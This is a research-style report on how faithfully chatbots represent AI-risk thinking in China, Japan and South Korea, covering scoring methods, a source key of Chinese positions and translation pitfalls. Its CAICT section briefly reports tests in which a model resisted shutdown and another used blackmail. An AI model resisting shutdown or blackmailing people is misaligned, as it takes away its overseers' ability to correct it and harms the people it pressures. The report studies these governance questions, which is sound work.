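# How accurately language models represent AI safety and governance thinking from outside the English-speaking world

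## The question and how an answer can be scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions. Analysts, journalists and officials now ask these chatbots how foreign governments see and respond to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the evidence first appears in laws, speeches, official reports, scientific papers and surveys in languages other than English, such as Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These documents are the primary sources, and a model's answer is faithful to the extent that it matches them.

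An analyst who reads no Chinese might ask a chatbot, in English, what China thinks about the risk of losing control of AI, where an advanced system acts in ways people can no longer correct or stop. The answer may be fluent, but the analyst cannot tell from its style whether it is accurate, and cannot read the documents needed to check it.

### Four kinds of error

The answer may repeat an English-language stereotype. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Tse, who heads the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, disputes the common claim that China "doesn't care about AI safety". Milder versions appear in English-language academic writing. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as part of national development planning, in contrast to Western frames of "speculative existential risk". Yet in September 2024 China's internet regulator had already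 overseen a safety framework that included a scenario in which future AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The academic description fits much of Beijing's industrial policy, but it would mislead the analyst if it were the whole answer.

An answer can also err by presenting a government's position as the view of the whole country. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, warns against assuming that Beijing's stated priorities cover everything that worries people in China. One of Wang's examples is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway and later a proposed national digital identity system. The authorities deleted her posts on the identity system and suspended her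 account. A summary of ministry statements could be accurate and still leave out her objections.

A model fabricates when it confidently states a specific claim, figure or reference that is false or does not exist, such as a law with a plausible title that no legislature passed. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) puts fabrication in a separate category from honest refusal, vague hedging and misattribution. A right-or-wrong score would treat an invented statistic the same as an admission of ignorance.

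A model may also leave a subject out of its answer or refuse to discuss it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested seven Chinese chatbots and ten Western ones on pro-China false claims. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that the Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time and the Western ones 24 per cent, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A silent omission is worse for the user than an open refusal, because the answer seems complete and nothing warns the user to look elsewhere.

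### Speaker and date

No country has a single view for a model to report. In China, for example, President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) summarises a September essay by the minister of state security on six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime. The regulator's framework is not binding, and the main purpose of the binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Outside government, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives results from a study of 61 Chinese media items about four Western essays on advanced AI. The researcher found that 85 per cent of the items took no position on the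 essays, and saw no coherent state-led narrative in them. In a survey of the public by the consultancy KPMG, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but Wang would not take that figure at face value because the state censors contrary opinion.

An answer that begins "China believes" has to pick among these voices, and careful human writers pick differently too. In September 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Beijing takes losing control of AI seriously enough to plan for it. A day later, under the same headline, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) stressed that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, and both accounts can be right. Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". China Media Project's *How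 China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that the standards the regulator issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety also encode the Party's control of information. The statement "China takes AI safety seriously" may therefore be true in a sense the English reader does not expect.

An accurate answer must get right who said something and when. Until September 2024, an analyst could correctly have written that no Chinese AI safety framework spelled out a future loss of control. That became false when a framework released that month did so, and its 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in machine intelligence.

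### How a model arrives at its answer

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a body of text called the training corpus, and it can easily reproduce whatever appears there often. It can pick up English-language stereotypes this way, and also a government's line if the corpus contains much state-coordinated media (news text that a government scripts or curates, whether or not its name appears on it). It can also miss what the corpus leaves out. AI Frontiers describes a Chinese translation of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The translation was nearly complete, but a financial news provider had dropped the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A model whose corpus contained only that version of the essay would have no record of the paragraph. Where the corpus has little on a topic, the model can still produce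 fluent text, which is one source of fabrication.

The corpus also stops at a cutoff date. Hung lists July 2024 for one version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and August 2024 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so neither could have learned from its corpus about a framework published in September 2024. Hung adds that the last months before a cutoff are poorly represented because other writers have not yet had time to cite and copy recent material.

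Post-training is the later stage that tunes how the model answers, including its tone, its readiness to admit ignorance and the subjects it declines. Refusals often come from this stage. Wang notes that Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and testers have found systematic limits in major Chinese models on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. A company could also impose such limits earlier, by removing text from the corpus, or later, by adding a filter around the finished product. An outsider who sees only the refusal usually cannot tell at which stage the limit was imposed.

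Many chatbots use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, for example by web search, for the model to read before it answers. Retrieval can correct an out-of-date answer, but the answer can also repeat faults in the documents. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the leading chatbots in NewsGuard's audits declined to answer 31 per cent of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, once they could search the web. By then they were repeating false claims in 35 per cent of cases (NewsGuard, 2025). Results vary with the product and the questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by Huo, used 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

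The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports another test, of more than 3,100 questions, in which four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as China's Global Times in 35 per cent of their answers on foreign policy. This is not always a fault for the analyst's question, because Global Times is reasonable evidence of an official line, provided the answer labels it as such.

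The language of a prompt affects what the model draws from its training and what a search returns. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, which they repeated 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, attribute the gap to the different sources and systems behind the two languages. These audits concern false news stories, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a chatbot misreports a ministry's AI policy. But they do show errors entering through training and search, which also shape answers to policy questions.

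### Precision and coverage

Two scores, precision and coverage, measure most of what can go wrong in an answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the primary sources support. Coverage is the share of the main positions in those sources that the answer mentions.

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

coverage = positions mentioned ÷ positions in the source key

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes a procedure for scoring long answers. A language model splits the answer into short, self-contained claims. A model judge, which is a model that scores other models' answers, marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by documents the researchers retrieved. The researchers also extract from those documents a list of facts that a good answer should include. The judge checks which of these facts appear in the answer to measure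 its coverage, which the paper calls "recall".

The source key for a country's positions on AI is a list of the main positions, each with its speaker and date. People who read the language compile it by hand from the original texts. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is a useful model for this work. It compares Chinese and American documents topic by topic and tracks which company or ministry wrote what.

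Suppose the analyst's chatbot makes 10 claims about China and loss of control. Six are supported, two are out of date, one attributes the state security minister's words to Xi, and one cites a law that does not exist. Precision is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. If the source key lists eight positions and the answer mentions four, coverage is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. A lenient scorer who penalised only the invented law would give the same answer a precision of 0.9, so a published accuracy figure means little without its scoring rule.

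An answer can have high precision and still be worthless. Suppose an answer makes four claims: the 2024 framework described a loss of control, the 2025 version went further, Xi called for human control, and guidelines of May 2026 listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). All four are true, so precision is 1.0. But they all express one position, official concern about loss of control, so coverage against the same eight-position key is 0.125. The analyst would probably conclude that this concern dominates Chinese regulation. A second answer could describe only content control and industrial planning, also without a false statement, and leave the analyst with the opposite impression. A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is undefined and its coverage is zero.

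Coverage is also an imperfect measure, because a model can raise it by writing more. On one set of open-ended questions, Jafari and colleagues found the highest coverage, 44.4 per cent, in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which made about eight claims for every fact on the list and had the lowest precision, 28.6 per cent. GPT-4o mini came close on coverage with far fewer claims and had the best precision. Three of the six models scored higher on coverage than on precision on this set, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision. All six models are old or small by late 2026, so the method is more useful here than the scores.

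Choosing the positions on the list takes judgement. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that in most cases nobody can write down every claim an ideal long answer should contain. A fixed key avoids this problem, but the score then depends on who chose the eight positions. Jafari and colleagues partly address this by weighting each fact by importance. If the four positions missing from the invented answer each count double, its coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

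### What existing tests measure

Researchers have built several kinds of test related to this question. Some, like Hung's, check the figures a model gives against a database. Others use questions about local facts, ideally written from scratch by speakers of the language instead of translated from English. Tests of stance measure whether an answer favours, opposes or is neutral towards a government or policy. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) does this for American and Chinese models in English and Chinese. A model could give neutral answers and still misreport a law, or give a country's patent count correctly but be unable to report what its ministers have said in speeches.

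A model can also be asked to work from a document it is given. According to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the pressing error for civil servants is often a detail that the supplied material does not support. Models can also judge the same text differently. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), four general-purpose models gave the antitrust content of the EU's Digital Markets Act scores from 78.75 to 100, while a model calibrated to the study's own rubric gave it 50.31. Success on such tasks would not show the analyst whether a chatbot can find the right Chinese document in the first place, and neither would exam results. Three of the ten models in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) scored above 90 per cent on all four professional exams in privacy and AI governance, but these exams test knowledge of general principles and of laws such as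 the EU's data protection regulation. None of these tests alone measures how faithfully a model represents a country's positions.

No published study appears to score models' prose accounts of national positions on AI risk. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), which is similar in form, asks a model to vote as a permanent member of the UN Security Council on draft resolutions that failed, then compares its answer with the country's real vote. A simulated vote in favour where the country voted against scores +1, the reverse scores −1, and confusing either vote with an abstention scores +0.5 or −0.5. Because the scores are summed, two equal errors in opposite directions give zero, the same as a perfect record, so the test can detect a lean in one direction but miss inaccurate answers.

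*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) is the closest study in substance. It tested seven models, in English and without documents or web search, on four parties in Japan and four in South Korea. The answer key came from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders record what share of each election manifesto deals with each subject. When the models were asked how much emphasis a party gave an issue, they chose the right level on a four-level scale 22.4 per cent of the time. Answering "not a stated priority" every time would have scored 37.9 per cent. The models did better when asked which of a country's four parties stressed an issue most. They were right 58.1 per cent of the time, against 22.2 per cent for the best fixed guess.

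The wrong levels were mostly too high. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2 per cent of cases, where the manifestos justified 33.7 per cent. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent, so the models could use the scale and probably lacked the knowledge. (With the answer in the prompt, this was a far easier task than reading a manifesto.)

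Accuracy alone also hid a large difference between models. All seven had the same instruction to admit ignorance, but Claude Sonnet did so on 54.2 per cent of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on none. Gemini had slightly more correct answers, 25.5 per cent against 20.8, but it was wrong by two levels or more on 43.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.8 per cent for Claude.

The manifesto data record how much a party wrote about an issue, not what it wanted, and AI risk was not among the ten issues. Attia and Chudziak hypothesize that answers to "how risky" or "how important" questions may follow the same pattern. If they are right, an analyst would do better to ask a chatbot which of several governments stresses loss of control most than to ask how high the issue ranks in Beijing, and the second answer would probably be too high.

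## China: what the original texts say about AI risk

Scoring the analyst's chatbot on China first requires a source key. A workable one has eight positions, taken from speeches and documents of 2023 to 2026. Several of these texts have official English versions, so an analyst who reads no Chinese can learn more from them than one might expect. It is harder to know which texts to open and how the translators have rendered the word *anquan*.

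### Government texts

China's fullest official list of AI risks is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). The national computer emergency response centre and TC260, a committee that writes technical standards, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which guided the work. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the text and report that its acknowledgements include research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

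*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes the short passage on losing control in both Chinese and English. The passage describes AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control, and raises the possibility that AI becomes self-aware. The English version uses "may" for this, while the Chinese is slightly more cautious and begins with *bu paichu* (不排除), "one cannot rule out". The drafters suggest circuit breakers and a one-click control for extreme situations, and the first principle in an appendix is that humans keep the final decision.

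The Framework also warns that training data contain basic theory about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists could use AI to extract. It calls on developers to keep the sensitive material out of the data. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the only AI-related weapons risk that China's arms control white paper mentions is the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, and the paper leaves out cyber misuse.

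Sheehan and Singer also think Framework 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Flaws in such a model can spread to every product that developers build on it, and criminals can retrain it for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer find the framework's proposed remedy, more assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying.

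English summaries of the Framework disagree on how many categories of risk the 2024 version contains. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, gives two for the 2024 version and three for 2.0, while Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article, gives three for both. The Framework may not stay voluntary for long. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

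The standards that companies already have to meet begin with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. These come first among the 31 main risks that developers must guard against, according to China Media Project. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released the standards in March 2025, and they took effect that November. Each developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Companies must also file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it in China.

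President Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first in-person speech at the annual event. In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining hands to build a just and equitable system for global AI governance"; Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. Near the end, he asked for constant improvement of measures against loss of control (*shikong*, 失控).

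Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people want. *Kekong* (可控, "controllable") is an old word in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

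Right after the sentence on human control, Xi asks countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This is probably a criticism of American export controls on chips. He also wants to prevent AI from creating "new historical injustice" for developing countries. An answer that quotes only the sentence on human control makes the speech sound much more like a Western safety lecture than it was.

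### Companies, institutes and scientists

In May 2024 leading AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, but few Chinese firms were among them. Scott Singer, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), notes that the organisers had approached Chinese companies, so their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. In December 2024 an alliance of Chinese AI firms published its own AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), signed by seventeen companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises the commitments as covering safety teams, model testing, data protection, infrastructure security, transparency and safety research.

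Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, carries the July 2025 restatement in both languages. The restatement adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and new wording about risks in frontier fields. Companies promise to name a person responsible for safety, to attack their models before release to find faults (red-teaming), and to study how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. None of the seven commitments mentions AI escaping human control.

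The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese texts for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They describe it as a network of existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at its centre, whose main job is to represent China in international talks on catastrophic risk.

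The association does not test models, although several members do. Singer and his co-authors think the government backs it mainly because it wants a place in those talks. The association has had some effect on the agenda at home, or at least on the programme of the World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety in July 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about weapons misuse.

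One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a state think tank that also led the work on the company commitments. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance"), the commitments had 22 signatories by January 2026, 18 of which had disclosed what they were doing. The report acknowledges that alignment can fail and that people could lose technical control of a model. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 per cent of cases.

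These examples come from tests on American models. The figures from CAICT's own laboratory are for hallucination, or false output, which it found in more than 10 per cent of language models' answers. The paper also says that attention worldwide has moved from "macro" risks to those that hold back industrial use. It recommends tests for deceptive models, again using Western researchers' methods, but most of its advice is about data, deployment and company management. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranks risks similarly. The think tank accepts that people could lose control of human-level AI but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely soon.

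Some Chinese scientists have warned bluntly about AI risk. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, said in June 2025 that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and he called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long worked on extinction risk from AI.

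Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats safety as an engineering problem. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system he presented at the conference for testing models and agents at every stage of their development. His laboratory also builds advanced models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

It is unclear how far scientists such as Yao and Zeng speak for the Chinese government. According to the Geopolitechs article, much of the academic debate has little influence on policy, but Singer and colleagues saw signs in a speech by Xi that CnAISDA's experts may have been heard. A model's answer should therefore present Yao's and Zeng's warnings as the views of scientists.

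### The source key

| Speaker | Date and document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists (Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi) | 2023 to 2025, speeches and interviews | Very capable AI could deceive people and threaten human survival |
| AI companies | December 2024, AI Safety Commitments; restated July 2025 | Companies will voluntarily test models, disclose risks and study misuse |
| CnAISDA | February 2025, launch in Paris | China should take part in international talks on catastrophic AI risk |
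| Internet regulator (CAC) | March 2025, generative AI standards | Developers must control 31 risks, with political content first |
| TC260 and the emergency response centre | September 2025, Framework 2.0 | AI could escape human control, so people must keep the final decision |
| TC260 and the emergency response centre | September 2025, Framework 2.0 | AI could spread weapons knowledge, and open-weight models can spread faults and misuse |
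| CAICT | January 2026, research report | Loss of control is possible, but risks to industrial use need most of the work |
| Xi | July 2026, World AI Conference | AI must stay under human control, and countries should not use national security to hold others back |

A longer key could include the state security minister's essay of September 2026 and critics such as Lao Dongyan. Even with eight positions, an answer that relied only on the regulator and its two technical bodies could score at most 3/8, or 0.375, on coverage, however accurate it was.

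China's talks with the United States about AI change too quickly for a fixed entry to stay accurate. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution held an unofficial dialogue in Munich. The two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xi later told President Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

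In July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, described the official dialogue on AI as "still taking shape". Triolo, also writing after the July conference, expected the two governments to hold their first discussion of limits on frontier models in September.

### What *anquan* commits an author to

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("This *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), explains to engineers that the word can mean either safety or security. Safety is about whether a system will harm the people and things around it, while security is about whether something around the system, such as an attacker, will harm it. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian has a safety problem. If a hacker takes over its brakes, the security problem becomes a safety problem as well. Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保)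 for security.

In Chinese policy texts, *anquan* also has a political meaning that the engineering distinction between safety and security does not cover. Triolo notes that the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability in China than to rogue AI. Context usually shows which sense an author intends, but a translator still has to choose an English word, and that choice can change the meaning of a commitment.

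Chinese readers can lose the distinction between "safety" and "security" because the same word, *anquan* (安全), is used for both. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to mark a turn towards national security and crime. CAICT mentions the change in its Chinese report but leaves the new name in English. The old and new names would have been identical in Chinese.

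The translation of Xi's speech has the reverse problem. He promises to make AI *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). The English version of the Framework has "safe, reliable, and controllable" for the same three words, but the English version of the speech has "safe, secure and controllable". *Kekao* means "reliable", so the English speech replaces a promise that AI will work dependably with one about security.

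In Chinese, Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The English leaves out the balance between the two, so its readers see a government that stresses safety. An analyst who quoted it as proof of a safety-first policy would be relying on an emphasis introduced in translation.

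In the sixth commitment, the companies promise *qianyan anquan yanjiu* (前沿安全研究), translated as "frontier safety and security research". *Anquan* can mean either safety or security. A Western laboratory would take "frontier safety research" to include work on whether advanced models deceive their makers or resist correction, while "frontier security research" suggests work on attackers and misuse. The Chinese text goes on to mention only misuse (滥用), which favours the second reading, so the English appears to commit the companies to more than the Chinese clearly does.

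Even the safety association's name differs between Chinese and English. The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name, "China AI Safety and Development Association", puts safety before development and has "Association" in place of "Research Network".

*Shikong* ("loss of control") is also easy to misread. Tsinghua CISS found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing and had to assemble one. The Framework uses the word both for AI that escapes its operators' control and for weapons knowledge that reaches people who would misuse it. In the second case, the AI may be doing what its user asks. A chatbot that treated both uses as fear of rogue AI would overstate that fear.

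Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese texts on AI, uses both "safety" and "security", as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The slash is clumsy, but it shows readers that the Chinese doesn't specify which is meant, and a chatbot could use it too.

### "China does not care about AI safety"

The key contradicts this claim. Xi, the Framework and CAICT have all discussed losing control of AI, and 22 companies have signed safety commitments. The claim is even less accurate if *anquan* is taken in its political sense, because Beijing's firmest AI rules are about controlling content.

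The stereotype was easier to defend a few years ago. Lu recalls that Chinese leaders used to mention safety last in their remarks on AI, and that officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she sees officials taking a more active stance. A chatbot that repeats the old view may have learned it from commentary that was reasonable at the time.

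The narrower claim that China does little about catastrophic risk in practice has more support. Alvin Graylin, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, spoke to people from laboratories and others close to regulators at the 2026 conference. He reports that the leading laboratories mostly treat safety as legal compliance, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities (Graylin and colleagues). Several people told him that American chip restrictions left laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. He does not name his sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in blaming the restrictions.

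Sheehan and Singer had reached a compatible conclusion in October 2025, judging that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. In a sign of change since then, TC260 made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities for its safety standards in 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a related report on agents deals mostly with data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. An accurate answer would distinguish these early measures from Xi's much broader promises.

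### "China cares about the same safety risks as us"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote this sentence in a 2025 newsletter. Matt Sheehan argued more narrowly that the ambiguous phrase "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents had begun to include international concerns, especially about existential risk. Singer saw "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking on safeguards, citing the December 2024 commitments. In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied to all three, arguing that a shared vocabulary hid very different aims.

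Sheehan and Singer based their argument on the wording of policy documents and of the commitments. Colville used the CAC's standards and their list of contributors, which includes ten of the 17 companies behind the commitments. Colville infers that they probably understood "safety" in the commitments as the regulator does, with political security first. Sample test questions, partly written by a body involved in drafting the standards, support this reading of the standards. In those questions, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power.

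Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes, along with government-sponsored initiatives. These answers are consistent with the standards, but one question to three models is only an illustration.

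The standards are strong evidence of the regulator's priorities because companies have to meet them. They are weaker evidence of what the companies meant by their commitments, because the restated text covers red-teaming, data poisoning and misuse but does not mention core socialist values. A company can also comply with censorship rules and still worry about other dangers. Singer's evidence has a gap too, since the restated commitments do not mention loss of control and so cannot show that Chinese and Western companies agree about it.

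Framework 2.0, released two months after Colville's reply, gave the convergence side a better document to cite. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer quote the commentary and take the change seriously, but like Colville, they expect control of political content to remain the top priority. Their remaining disagreement with Colville is largely about how much weight the newer concerns carry.

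MIRI's July 2026 collection draws on public statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. MIRI uses them to argue that China has repeatedly signalled its willingness to coordinate on AI, which is a more modest claim than Clark's. The statements support this claim well, but the speakers made many of them to foreign audiences, in places such as Davos and the UN Security Council, where a government has good reason to sound cooperative. In some of the statements, the speakers only call for global governance and mention no particular danger.

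MIRI quotes Xi's call for human control but leaves out the next sentence, a complaint about national security. It also dates the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025, four months too late. MIRI cites a paper on the association that Singer and his co-authors published that June, and may have mistaken the paper's date for the founding date. A chatbot trained on the memo could easily repeat the mistake.

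The 2026 conference produced new evidence for both sides. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. He concludes that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress in Beijing, but that proposals to cooperate against criminals and terrorists might. Triolo left the same conference with the impression that thinking had changed a great deal in a year. He cites Zhou's testing work, a safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me", and Zeng's research group, which studies catastrophic and existential risks.

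Graylin and Triolo both rely on private conversations and their own impressions, which others cannot check. Graylin describes companies and regulators, while Triolo mostly describes institutes that evaluate models or study risk. Graylin also notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions, so the two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Some Chinese experts would reject the premise that China and the United States should fear the same things. Dong, of Tsinghua CISS, argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?") that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents its companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong contrasts this with China's description of AI safety as a global public good. The argument suits Beijing's diplomacy,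 but it is a real position, and Clark's sentence does not allow for it.

Measured against the key, Clark is right that the lists of risks overlap but wrong about their order. Loss of control and weapons misuse appear in Chinese texts in terms that a Western laboratory would recognise, partly because Chinese authors cite the same experiments. But the binding standards begin with political content, and Western laboratories do not share Xi's concern about countries that use national security to hold others back. A fair short answer would be that Chinese texts cover some of the same risks but rank them differently.

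### What an English-only reader would probably miss

No study has measured which Chinese statements on AI risk English-only readers miss, so this paragraph is a judgement. These readers are most likely to come across Xi's call for human control and the warnings of Yao and Zeng, which have official translations or were made to international audiences, and which collections such as MIRI's include. The launch of CnAISDA is also easy to find, though the date they find may be wrong.

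CAICT accepts that loss of control is possible but ranks it below data quality and deployment as a priority for companies. This position is the most likely to go missing because it is unlikely to make headlines. Ding has translated the report's main points, and Concordia AI published an English survey of the field, *State of AI Safety in China*, in 2026. But readers who don't know about these specialist sources can miss positions like CAICT's, because China then seems either to ignore the danger or to be alarmed by it.

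The order of the CAC's 31 risks probably comes next. English readers often know that China censors chatbots but may never connect this with "AI safety", although the Chinese standards treat censorship and AI safety as one subject. The limits of the company commitments are also easy to overlook, because the English title mentions both security and safety, and a reader has to go through all seven commitments to notice that none covers loss of control.

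Beyond the eight positions, there is a Chinese academic literature that English summaries rarely cover. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"), uses the Chernobyl disaster as a metaphor for an extreme AI accident and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The article shows that someone inside a Party institution could write about an AI catastrophe in 2025, in Chinese for a domestic audience. It isn't evidence of what the leadership thinks, because Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials.

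## Japan and South Korea: laws, experts and public opinion

English-language writers tend to describe Japan's AI law, nearly correctly, as one that promotes the technology and punishes nobody. They also tend to describe South Korea's as a copy of the EU's AI Act, which is mostly wrong. A chatbot that repeated either description would also miss most of what people in the two countries are arguing about.

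### What Japan's law requires

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, a typical English-language summary, calls the law an "innovation-first" blueprint that deliberately avoids strict rules and penalties. It links the law to the government's ambition to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country", a slogan that comes from a 2024 white paper and does not appear in the law. The OECD's shorter entry, *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026), also contrasts promotion with strict regulation.

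Japan's AI law has 28 articles in the government's translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), and most of its duties fall on the state. The government must write guidelines that follow international norms (Article 13). It must also study cases in which AI harms people's rights and use its findings to guide and advise companies and others (Article 16). A headquarters made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet drafts a national AI plan.

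The act covers companies mainly in Article 7, under which they are to "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with government measures. The Japanese for "must cooperate" is 協力しなければならない, the usual statutory wording for an obligation, whereas citizens and research institutes only have to endeavor to cooperate. It would therefore be wrong to say that the act imposes no obligations on companies, although it sets no penalty for those that refuse to cooperate.

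If a company's hiring software discriminated against women, this act would let the government investigate the case and advise the company, but not fine it. Other laws might still apply, and Japan's Cabinet Office presents the act as an addition to existing laws, so it would also be wrong to say that Japan does not regulate AI.

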